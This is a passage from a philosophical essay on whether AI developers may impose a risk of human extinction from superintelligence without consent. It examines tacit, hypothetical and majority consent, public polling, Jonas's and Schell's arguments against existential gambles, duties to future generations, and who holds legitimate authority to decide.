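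Hansson also objects that asking for consent means presenting a finished proposal that people can only accept or reject. This problem would remain even if we could collect everyone's answer. A villager below the dam might prefer a smaller rise in the water level, or a different source of electricity. Similarly, somebody who rejects superintelligence might welcome AI that can design drugs and do little else, but they couldn't say so if they were only asked to consent to superintelligence.

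### The comparison with geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by releasing sulphate particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Häggström thinks it may be the closest comparison to advanced AI in the literature, because it too would affect practically everyone. Under a set of guidelines called the Oxford Principles, geoengineering researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their informed consent beforehand.

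Wong argues in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that this ideal is very hard to meet. Nobody could ask every person on Earth, and many of those affected have not been born. Scientists can't fully inform people about effects that they can't predict themselves. Consent is also hardly voluntary when nobody can opt out of a change to the atmosphere. All these difficulties also apply to superintelligence.

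In 2009 David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research. By 2013 they had replaced it with a requirement that the decision come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong points out that this may still involve consent, but to the institutions rather than to each decision. He thinks the choice between the two depends on what kind of democracy people want. Those who want citizens to take part directly will insist on actual agreement, while supporters of representative government may be satisfied with institutions that people would accept.

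Geoengineering also raises the question of when to ask for the public's consent. Some writers fear that research leads almost automatically to deployment, because the people and institutions involved gain a stake in continuing. They conclude that even the research needs justifying to the public. The worry is at least as strong for AI, since developers already sell the products of their research and use the money to build the next system. If the public voted only when a superintelligence was ready to launch, many fortunes and careers would already depend on launching it.

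The comparison with releasing sulphate to cool the planet understates the case for asking people's consent to the risk from AI. People who regretted releasing sulphate could stop, and although the warming it had masked would return, they would still be around to deal with it. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to stop it.

### Agreeing by using the products

A developer might say that people have already agreed to the risk. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and many pay for them, which helps fund the research. This would be tacit consent, which people give through their behaviour rather than in words. Tacit consent can be valid, as when a patient sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and holds out an arm for a blood test.

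The gesture counts because both people know what it means. It also covers only the blood test, and would not permit the nurse to inject an experimental drug. Someone who asks ChatGPT to correct a letter has agreed to have the letter corrected, and no convention makes this consent to superintelligence. OpenAI could try to create such a convention by adding a sentence to its terms of use. But the billions of people who have never used its products would not have agreed to anything, and a customer who objected to the sentence and left would be in just as much danger as before. Defenders of organ donation schemes that presume consent say that anyone who objects can easily opt out, which is not true of a risk of human extinction.

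A more careful version of the argument infers consent from the risks that people accept elsewhere. If people put up with the danger from cars, perhaps they have in effect agreed to any new technology that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that this requires a common measure of risk, which we lack when the probabilities are unknown. The argument also assumes that we can infer what people would accept in one area of life from what they accept in another, and it lets the experts who make the comparison decide for everyone else.

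Even if we ignore these objections, the argument doesn't help a developer who thinks the risk is large, because accepting the risk of cars wouldn't show that anyone accepts a much larger one. Road crashes kill roughly one American in 9,000 each year, and Hubinger's estimate for AI works out to about ninety times that risk.

### What rational people would agree to

Doctors may perform an emergency operation on an unconscious patient when nobody can find out what she wants, on the ground that she would agree if she were awake. This is hypothetical consent, agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. It is a good reason to save her life, but a surgeon could not appeal to it if she were awake and could be asked. Most people can be asked whether they accept the risk from advanced AI, so anyone who wants to impose that risk cannot appeal to their hypothetical consent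 either.

Some philosophers give hypothetical consent a larger role. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi assumed they would each have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position and would choose the society with the highest expected utility. Rawls assumed they would have no basis for estimating the probabilities, and thought they would choose the society whose worst position is least bad.

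Applied to superintelligence, these ideas lead to opposite conclusions. Harsanyi's people might accept Bostrom's gamble at a very high risk, because the 1,400-year lives would dominate the calculation. Rawls's people would judge the gamble by its worst possible outcome and probably refuse. Neither philosopher designed his theory for this purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, not knowing whether we will be rich or poor in an imaginary society is very different from not knowing whether a real machine will kill us. We can't determine what rational people would agree to without first deciding how rational people deal with risk, which was already in dispute.

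The philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned in 1975 whether hypothetical consent has any force of its own. Wong explains that an agreement nobody made can't make a decision legitimate. If fair conditions and good reasons make the decision legitimate, we can point to those directly, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Wong also doubts that people with different ideas of a good life would accept the same imaginary conditions. One person may think a thousand-year life a blessing, while another thinks seventy years is enough.

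A less abstract proposal is to follow what the actual public would decide if it were well informed. Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have both suggested doing this for some policies that depend on science, instead of following an actual vote, because most voters can't make use of what scientists know. The suggestion has some appeal for AI, where even experts disagree about the basics. But the philosopher Arnon Keren argues that such an imagined decision is at most evidence and has no authority. If the dam company could prove that well-informed villagers would approve of raising the water, it would have good evidence that the plan was in their interest, but it would still have to ask them.

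### Consent by majority

Häggström accepts that the medical rules don't fit a project of this size, but he denies that this frees the companies to go ahead. He wants collective consent, meaning agreement by a group through a procedure that binds members who disagree. In *Full speed ahead!* he says the least we can ask for before anyone takes "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity" is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

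This is much more practical than unanimity because no single objector could block the launch. The decision would rest with billions of people rather than Harris's six. But Häggström also wants voters who know a good deal about the risk from AI, and election campaigns in which it is a central issue. He says we have neither. The voters would also need a clear question. Steven Boykey Sidley, who wrote the column in the Daily Maverick, wants to put AI to a vote but admits he has no idea what the question should be.

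The obvious objection is that if two-thirds of the world voted in favour, some 2.7 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. Wong notes that philosophers disagree about whether a group's consent is really consent. He also distinguishes a decision's legitimacy from the moral justification owed to each person it endangers. A vote might make the decision legitimate without providing that justification, as happened with the family in the house below the dam. Whether a vote can even make it legitimate depends on why a majority may bind a minority, which is a question about authority.

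Swedish law has a rule between a majority vote and a veto for each person. A municipality can refuse to host a nuclear waste repository, so the people most at risk can protect themselves as a group even if the rest of the country wants it built, but an outvoted resident has no veto. If one municipality refuses, the government can look for another. A country that refused superintelligence could not move the risk elsewhere, so giving each country a veto would again allow a few people to decide for everyone.

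More than two billion people are too young to vote. When patients can't make their own medical decisions, the rules usually let someone close to them decide. Parents could do the same for their children, but a parent's ballot allows only one answer for the whole family. Launching advanced AI can be worth the risk for the old but not for the young, so a parent who votes out of self-interest could vote against their child's interest. Even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not include the consent of people not yet born.

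A heart patient might object that Häggström's rule is lopsided, since it requires a majority vote to launch but no vote to hold back. If 45% of humanity wanted to take the risk, they would lose their chance of a cure without having agreed to that either. The rule makes sense only if endangering people needs more justification than failing to rescue them.

### What people say when asked

The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey in which 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 people online between 29 September and 5 October, recruiting them through text messages and a panel, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

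The institute is not a neutral sponsor, since that October it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64% figure, but two of them work for the institute. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

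A poll without this connection gave a similar result. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 American adults that the polling company Verasight sponsored and ran between 30 July and 4 August. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. About 67% were in favour, 36% of them strongly, while 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. The wording may have increased support, since it mentioned experts who wanted a pause but not the possible downsides, such as delayed cures or a lead for China.

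American registered voters still favoured caution when a Fox News poll mentioned China in December 2025. Eight in ten wanted careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI. However, most people in a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans thought the United States had to win the AI competition, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Unless opinion changed sharply within the year, many people want their country to be both careful and first. They may not have considered what they would give up if it couldn't be both.

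Americans became more pessimistic about AI in general over the following months. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The question was only about daily life, though, and people can dislike chatbots at work without fearing extinction, or the reverse.

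These answers don't show what probability of extinction people would accept. Those who want proof of safety may reject any risk, or may mean only that a superintelligence should be safe enough. A pollster could ask them to choose between risks of 1%, one in 10,000 and one in a million, with and without the promise of much longer lives. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even 1%, which such a survey could test. The results might be hard to interpret, since people who have never thought about the question may not distinguish clearly between very small probabilities.

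### Why a poll is not consent

A woman who says in a survey that she would be willing to have heart surgery has not given a surgeon permission to operate. She was describing her attitude, and nobody told her that anything would follow from her answer. Consent changes what other people may do, so she has to know that she is giving it and what it allows. A poll also reaches only a sample of the public. Even if the pollster can estimate fairly accurately what everyone else would have said, treating that estimate as their permission would again rely on hypothetical consent.

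A poll is still useful evidence about consent, though it can more easily show that consent is missing than that people have given it. If two-thirds of Americans want development to wait, a developer can hardly claim that the American public tacitly agrees to its plans. If two-thirds had wanted to go ahead, a vote would have been worth holding, but the developer would still have had to win it. These polls also cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if every American approved, that would fall far short of Häggström's majority.

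Opinions also change, as Quinnipiac's figures did in less than a year. A patient who agreed to surgery last month can still withdraw her consent on the way to the operating theatre, and the surgeon has to stop. Similarly, people who approved of superintelligence one year might learn something alarming about it the next. Their earlier approval could not justify a launch that most of them now opposed, so developers would have to ask again as the systems became more powerful, and one last time before doing anything irreversible.

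## Whether the living may stake the future of humankind

If developers did ask and every person alive said yes, nobody living could complain that a company had gambled with their life without permission. But later generations would have had no vote, and a failed launch could prevent them all from existing or leave them in a world that humans no longer controlled. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, observed that "the non-existent has no lobby", and that by the time future people can complain, the culprits will be gone.

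### What unanimous consent would cover

A patient who agrees to surgery gives up her own claim not to be cut open, but she can't give up anyone else's. Similarly, a family may agree to bet its house at a casino if the house belongs to them. If a grandfather left it in trust for all his descendants, the agreement of the people now living in it is not enough. The dispute about humanity's future is partly about whether it belongs to the people now alive or is held in trust for later generations as well.

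Even a unanimous vote to accept the risk would soon be out of date, because about 130 million people are born each year. After ten years, more than a billion people born since the vote would be alive, and an AI system that escaped control then would endanger all of them without their having been asked. So even someone who cares nothing about distant generations can't treat one vote as final.

Extinction and a permanent loss of control also raise different problems. If humanity died out, no later generation would exist to say it had never agreed. If people survived under a superintelligence they couldn't remove, their grandchildren would have to live with a decision they had no chance to reject.

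### Jonas on wagers

Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) starts from the fact that every action is partly a bet, because nobody fully controls the consequences. Since people's lives are entangled, the stake nearly always includes something that belongs to others. Jonas allows us to bet what is ours, and sometimes to put other people's interests at risk too, as long as we don't do it frivolously.

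Jonas then asks whether anyone may stake everything that other people have, including their lives. He answers that this is normally forbidden, but that a statesman may lead his country into a war that could destroy it if the alternative is destruction or slavery. He reasons that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so the statesman may not take the same risk to make a comfortable country more glorious.

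This distinction rules out the great gambles of technology. Jonas says, in a passage reprinted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas*, that such ventures aim to keep improving on what people have already achieved and, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on earth, rather than to save what exists or remove something unbearable. Launching superintelligence so that everyone could live for 1,400 years would be a clear example.

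Jonas's last step is to extend the argument from one nation to humankind. A statesman can suppose that his citizens would accept the danger of war to escape slavery, and if he loses, other nations will survive. But nobody can suppose that future humanity would agree to its own non-existence. Jonas adds that we would have to reject such an agreement even if we could suppose it, because humanity has no right to commit suicide. He grants that an individual may have that right in some circumstances, but he thinks humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, which no individual has. He concludes that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as the Claremont Review of Books quotes him.

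Jonas includes humanity's "essence" because he does not think survival is enough. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) explain in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* that he recognises a duty to ensure that human beings exist and a duty to keep them capable of being truly human. He ranks both duties above human happiness. His argument therefore also covers a permanent loss of control to a superintelligence, even one that kept people comfortable while making all their important decisions.

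Those people might be perfectly content. Jonas replies that their failure to protest would be the worst accusation of all against us, because we might have shaped their wishes ourselves. This is a good reply to a developer who points to satisfied customers, since the developer could otherwise excuse anything by building a system that changes what people want. But it also allows Jonas to overrule contented people for the sake of an idea of humanity they may not share.

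Jonas's distinction between averting the worst and pursuing improvement has a similar difficulty, because it depends on whose worst outcome we consider. Bostrom's heart patient will die without a cure, so for her the cure averts the worst rather than improving a tolerable life. Jonas can answer that her death is a disaster for her but no threat to humankind, which has always survived the deaths of its members. Many patients would object to his choice to consider only the worst outcome for humankind.

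Jonas also doubted that abolishing death would be good for humanity. In his 1972 lecture he warned of "a world of old age with no youth", because people who never died would leave no room for new ones. With Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, a stable population of eight billion would need fewer than six million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Even a successful launch could therefore lead to far fewer births, unless the population kept growing. Jonas said he was raising a question rather than judging the matter, though he admitted to a bias.

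### Schell on nuclear extinction

The American journalist Jonathan Schell reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Nobody could be sure then whether a full-scale nuclear war would kill everyone, and it is still uncertain. Schell argued that this uncertainty should not reassure anybody.

Schell wrote that extinction would bring a second loss on top of billions of deaths, because it would also put an end to births. Nobody would be left to mourn the dead, rebuild and have children, as survivors of an ordinary disaster can, and everything that people had made together would lose its meaning. He called the stake infinite in human terms. Since a fraction of infinity is still infinity, and nobody would get another chance if we lost, he thought that even a small chance of extinction gave us no right to gamble.

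The point about second chances is the stronger part of this argument. A society that expects to make mistakes has good reason to avoid the one it could never correct, whether the cause is a war or an AI system.

Schell's appeal to infinity has a consequence he surely wouldn't have accepted. If every fraction of an infinite stake is equally infinite, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is as bad as a 99% risk, and reducing the larger risk to the smaller would achieve nothing. If the stake is enormous but finite, a smaller risk is better, but then some risks may be small enough to take.

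### If refusing is also dangerous

Refusing AI could also lead to an extinction that AI would have prevented, yet Jonas and Schell both write as if we could avoid staking humanity's future. Because refusing carries this risk too, Jonas's rule, taken literally, would forbid every option, as Sunstein says strict precaution does. Schell's infinite loss would count against both building AI and refusing it.

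Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that Jonas's rule is stricter than the precautionary principle, since the mere possibility of the worst is enough for Jonas. Applied that strictly, the rule gives no guidance here, so it is more useful as a comparison.

Jonas wanted what he called an emergency ethics, which would put preservation and prevention ahead of progress. By that standard, launching superintelligence to save humanity would be permissible, much as a statesman may risk war to save his country, but only if it averted more danger than it created and no safer remedy was available. Longer lives and greater wealth wouldn't count in its favour. Someone who would still launch it if every nuclear weapon and dangerous virus disappeared can't honestly justify it as a rescue.

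We can test the rescue argument with rough numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from unaligned AI and about one in six from all causes. That leaves about 7% for everything except AI. On those figures, even a superintelligence that removed every other danger would remove less risk than it added. But Ord's figures are guesses, and someone who expected engineered viruses to become much more dangerous could reach the opposite conclusion.

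### What would be lost

Someone who rejects Jonas's idea of a duty to exist still has to explain why extinction would be so bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of dying out from the condition of no longer existing. Nearly everyone agrees that dying out would be bad if it involved suffering or premature death, but people disagree about the condition that follows. To illustrate this disagreement, Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, and asks how the last person's death affects how bad the catastrophe is.

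On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves, so losing the last 1% of humanity is no worse than losing any other 1%. On further-loss views, losing the last 1% is much worse, because humanity also loses its whole future. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. On pro-extinctionist views, things improve once everyone is dead, because a world without people is better than one with them.

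These views differ most clearly when nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection, since everyone chose freely, but further-loss theorists would still call it a tragedy. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

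On an equivalence view, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is about as bad as 800 million expected deaths, plus the suffering involved. That is more than enough reason to reject most gambles. But the objection is entirely on behalf of the people who would suffer and die, so they can waive it. If everyone understood and freely accepted the risk, an equivalence theorist would have little left to object to except the danger to children, who can't consent.

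Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone. But Torres thinks extinction could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't. In hard times people comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and they would lose that comfort if extinction were coming. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if we knew extinction was coming soon, many of us would lose interest in much of what makes life worthwhile. So the living have a stake in the future even if the unborn have no claims. A sudden, painless extinction would spare them this despair, though it would still cut their lives short.

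On a further-loss view, the living can't waive the whole objection to a gamble, because part of the loss isn't theirs. How much that part adds to the case against the gamble depends on what people think would be lost. Someone who mainly regrets the end of music, science and friendship may see it as a serious addition to eight billion deaths, while someone who counts every happy life that might have followed may think it matters far more than the deaths.

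Other losses also count against refusing the gamble forever. Transhumanists hope that technology will turn us into cleverer beings with much longer and happier lives, and they think humanity would lose that future if it never built the technology. They therefore have reason to want superintelligence eventually, as well as to want it to be safe.

Even most pro-extinctionists would reject the gamble. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, believes that humanity should die out by having no children. He opposes killing people to bring this about, which is what a hostile superintelligence would do. He would hardly welcome a successful launch either, since it could prolong humanity's existence. Only fringe groups favour exterminating people. One of them, the Gaia Liberation Front, calls humanity a cancer on the biosphere.

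People who agree that we must avoid human extinction may also mean different things by it. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. Torres points out that under such definitions, a superintelligence might kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Anyone voting on a 10% risk of extinction would need to know whether "humanity" included machines.

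### A contractualist account

Contractualism comes close to an equivalence view, because it holds that only particular people can object to an act. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections to letting humanity die out: it might prevent many happy lives, end civilisation and rational life, kill existing people, or cause them distress.

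She accepts that death, pain and distress give people grounds to reject a principle that permits extinction, but not that the loss of happy future lives does, because someone who never exists has no point of view from which to object. She also denies that the end of civilisation is grounds for rejection in itself, since a civilisation is not a person. Torres quotes her as saying that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it "had no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests".

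Consent is unusually powerful here because if everyone alive freely agreed to a launch, the risk would not be involuntary and the main objection would disappear. Without unanimity, a developer has to answer the complaint of each person who objects to being put in danger. The size of the future that humanity might lose does not make that complaint stronger or weaker.

Many people will find this too permissive. It implies that a generation could use up the planet for its own enjoyment and let humanity end, and would do nothing wrong if everyone agreed. Finneron-Burns could reply that such agreement would never happen, since many parents want grandchildren. That is probably true, but future generations would then depend on how much the living happen to care about them.

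Contractualists can still let future people object if those people will actually exist, as they would if humanity survived losing control of AI. But it is surprisingly hard to say what future people's complaint would be.

### People who would not have existed otherwise

Imagine a woman named Maya, born in 2130. Her ancestors launched a superintelligence a century earlier, and it took control of the world. It gives people food, medicine and entertainment, but they can't govern themselves or switch it off. Maya's life is limited but still worth living, and she complains that her ancestors should have waited.

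If they had waited, though, Maya would never have been born. The launch changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. Even if the same couple had met in both histories, conceiving a month later would have produced a different child. After a few generations, the world would have been full of different people. So Maya can't say that waiting would have given her a better life.

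*On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a thesis about Jonas, explains the non-identity problem with Parfit's example of a society that uses up its natural resources. The people who later live with the shortages would not have existed without that policy, so they seem to have no basis for blaming the society that chose it.

The non-identity problem weakens the claim that a reckless launch wrongs the unborn, at least if wronging people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It doesn't excuse harming children who are already alive, or creating people whose lives are so miserable that they would have been better off never existing.

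Extinction leaves even less room for a complaint. Maya at least exists and can resent her situation. If everyone died in 2030, she would never be born, so on a person-affecting view, extinction would not deprive her, or the trillions of others who might have lived, of anything.

Developers also can't claim that the launch will make distant generations better off. A successful launch would change who exists too, so if Maya has no complaint about a bad outcome, her counterpart in a good outcome has no reason to be grateful.

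One reply is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. In a 1982 example by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple agree to have a child whom they will sell as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the couple would not have had a child without the sale. Yet most people would say the couple wrong the child, because nobody should be a slave.

Maya could similarly complain that, if people have a right to govern themselves, her ancestors wronged her by creating a world in which nobody could exercise it. This is a strong reply if people survive but lose control, but it can't explain what is wrong with extinction, which leaves nobody with rights to violate.

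### Trustees for people who don't exist

Jonas avoids the non-identity problem because he doesn't base our duty on the rights of particular future people. He thought responsibility for the future had to be independent of rights and reciprocity, according to an essay in Philosophy World Democracy. His model is a parent's care for a baby, who can give nothing in return. Jonas had already described human beings as mortal trustees of something immortal in 1961, according to Theis (2019) in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*.

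He argues that being able to have purposes is good in itself. Even someone who wanted to be free of all purposes would have that freedom as a purpose. What is good in itself ought to exist, and when it comes under our power, we have a duty to preserve it. Modern technology has put humanity's existence under our power, so we must preserve humanity, whoever its future members turn out to be.

The first step is weak. A person who tries to give up all purposes may be in an awkward position, but this only shows that the person has a purpose, not that the world is better for containing purposes. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* adds that, for Jonas, all living things have purposes, if only to stay alive. The argument might therefore give us duties to every organism, so he needs another reason for putting humans first.

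The comparison with parents also has limits. Parents must care for the children they have, but hardly anyone thinks a couple who decide not to have children have neglected anyone. The comparison supports a duty to look after future generations if there are any, but it doesn't show that we must ensure there are some. In a passage Theis quotes, Jonas admits that a duty towards people who don't yet exist is hard to justify in theory, and perhaps impossible without religion.

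Ordinary trusteeship is a more modest version of the idea. A trustee manages property for others and may not treat it as personal wealth. Under England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a court can agree to change a trust on behalf of people not yet born, but only if the change would benefit them. The law therefore already lets someone decide for people who can't consent, but not ignore their interests. A company or a parliament deciding about AI could accept the same limit.

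The case for treating humanity's future as something the living hold in trust is that they inherited their languages, knowledge and institutions from people who expected others to come after them. This is a weaker basis than a legal document would be, because someone may accept an inheritance without accepting a duty to have heirs. But it doesn't depend on knowing who the heirs will be, so the non-identity problem doesn't undermine it.

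A good trustee sometimes takes risks. If the family house is on fire, the trustee may have to damage it to save it. Similarly, trustees of humanity's future might launch superintelligence to prevent a worse danger. But they couldn't justify the launch mainly by the extra centuries they themselves would live, because trustees may not gamble with the property for their own profit. On this view, even a unanimous vote would be a poor reason for a launch if people had voted only for their own benefit.

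### Value that doesn't depend on who exists

The other main reply to the non-identity problem is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. On this impersonal view, a future full of free people is better than one full of people like Maya, even if the two futures contain entirely different people. The view can also explain why extinction would be bad even with nobody left to regret it.

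The simplest impersonal view is total utilitarianism, which judges the world by the sum of well-being in it. That sum can be enormous when it includes future people. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might yet live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Some later writers imagine humans spreading through the universe and running conscious minds on vast computers, and they estimate 10<sup>58</sup> possible people.

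Nobody knows whether such minds are possible or would be happy. But even with Sagan's figure, the people alive today make up less than 0.002% of the total, so their wishes hardly count. Total utilitarianism would require them to refuse a risk that lowered the expected value of the future, even if everyone alive wanted to take it. It could also require them to accept a launch that most of them dreaded. Torres objects that the theory treats people as interchangeable containers of value.

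Someone with an impersonal view can think it important for humanity to continue without thinking that 500 trillion people are 500 times as important as one trillion. Jonas insisted that humanity ought to continue however happiness was distributed. A moderate view like this gives the future considerable weight without letting it overwhelm the interests of everyone alive. But it is less precise than a sum, and people will disagree about how much risk it allows.

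### The cost of delay and the cost of added risk

Bostrom argues in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed, even though delaying technology could mean that far fewer people ever live. He calculates that if humanity could eventually settle our local group of galaxies and its neighbours, every second of delay loses room for about a hundred trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it.

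We can check the reasoning with Sagan's much smaller future of 500 trillion lives over ten million years, which is 50 million lives a year if they are spread evenly. Suppose, pessimistically, that each year of delay loses all of that year's lives. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point loses 1% of the whole future in expectation, or five trillion lives, which is as many as 100,000 years of delay would lose.

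If the future lasts *T* years and each year is worth the same, a delay of *d* years loses at most *d*/*T* of the future's value. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than that. If *T* is ten million, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only one in ten million. When we counted only deaths among people alive today, it had to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, nearly 80,000 times as much. For a future of a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, the length Bostrom mentions.

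So far, the only drawback of waiting has been lost time. But humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waits, as in Binder's model. This is why some people think that concern for future generations supports building AI sooner. Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and 50 years of research would lower this to 2%. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would immediately end all other threats to humanity's existence. The table shows humanity's chance of survival.

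| Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | Launch now | Launch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 76% |

Waiting is better if the other dangers add up to less than about 0.17% a year. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to roughly 0.08% a year, which favours waiting. The comparison also assumes the best case for an early launch, in which superintelligence would prevent every other catastrophe. It might fail to prevent some, and it might help people build the weapons we hoped it would protect us from.

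Concern for the distant future also changes which dangers matter. A nuclear war that killed 90% of humanity would be almost as bad as extinction for people alive today, but if the survivors could rebuild within a few thousand years, it would be a brief setback to someone who cares mainly about the next ten million years. Wars and pandemics that humanity could recover from therefore give that person little reason to launch advanced AI early, unless they might leave the survivors permanently worse off.

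None of this supports a permanent ban. If superintelligence could be made safe and would protect humanity for millions of years, refusing to build it could eventually be worse than launching it. Waiting is not useful in itself either. If nobody did any safety research during those 50 years and other dangers posed a 0.1% risk each year, the launch would still carry a 10% risk, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 90% to about 86%.

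## Who has the right to decide for everyone

Even if waiting is the better choice, it doesn't follow that a company that waits had the right to make that choice for everyone. People sometimes make excellent decisions for everyone without the authority to do so, and having full authority doesn't always prevent terrible ones.

### Right decisions by the wrong people

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass such warnings on. Instead, he correctly reported a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The online essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists him among people who did great good by acting on their own judgement.

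Nobody had given Petrov the right to decide whether his country was under attack, and nobody had consented to his guess. Most of us are glad of the result, but few would want to leave such decisions to whichever officer is on duty. Petrov's excuse was that he had only minutes to decide, which a developer who has spent years planning a launch can't claim.

A decision can also be legitimate even if it is wrong and the people it binds never consented. A court may imprison a man who never agreed to its authority, and its verdict binds him even if an honest jury made a mistake. He has a serious complaint about the verdict, but it differs from that of someone locked in a cellar by a mob, who can object that the mob had no right to imprison him at all.

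### Where authority comes from

The court differs from the mob partly because it follows a fair procedure. It hears both sides and applies the same rules to everyone, so even the loser can see the outcome as more than somebody's whim. In politics, the usual fair procedure is a vote in which each person counts equally.

Accountability matters too. Voters can remove a government, and a higher court can overturn a verdict. These checks mostly come after the decision, but officials are more careful when they expect to answer for the results. After an existential catastrophe, it would be too late to hold anyone to account, so accountability for superintelligence would require someone independent who can stop the decision-makers beforehand.

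People who decide for others also owe them reasons. Theorists of public justification say these must be reasons that people with different values could accept. "It will make our shareholders rich" isn't such a reason, but "it will probably cure your mother" might be, even for someone who finds the risk too high. The public must also be able to examine the reasons. The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere had excellent reasons, but they worked in secret.

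Competence is the most controversial ground for a right to decide. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, want whoever governs the arrival of superintelligence to have uncommon wisdom and technical understanding. A decision-maker who can't follow a technical argument will struggle to judge between experts who disagree. But the philosopher David Estlund warns against inferring authority from expertise alone. My doctor may know better than I do how I should live, but she still has no right to run my life. Competence works better as a minimum requirement for authority than as a source of it.

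### Everyone a decision affects

Even a fair vote requires deciding who can vote. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) argues that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

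Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the air from a giant gun. Some regions get a better climate and others get worse storms. Even if Americans stood to gain and fully supported him, people in the stormier countries would have no democratic way to object. In the novel, one country sends soldiers.

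In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl thought that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he was uneasy about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

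Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that we can't limit the vote to people whom a decision actually affects. Suppose a country votes on damming a river that flows into its neighbour. The neighbour is affected, and so entitled to vote, only if the dam is approved. Nobody could therefore draw up the list of voters until after the count, but the result of the count depends on who is on the list. Goodin concludes that the vote belongs to "all interests possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda" (quoted in Angell 2020), which would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything.

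Many people would reject a principle that gives Peruvians a vote on bus timetables in Leeds. Goodin has since offered a more practical version, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's (2024) *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*. He argues that neighbours had good reason to form one electorate when they affected one another far more often and more deeply than they affected strangers. Distance was a proxy for those effects, and it has become a poor one. Outsiders might therefore vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, so Leeds could still set its own bus timetables. Federal states divide powers between levels of government in much the same way.

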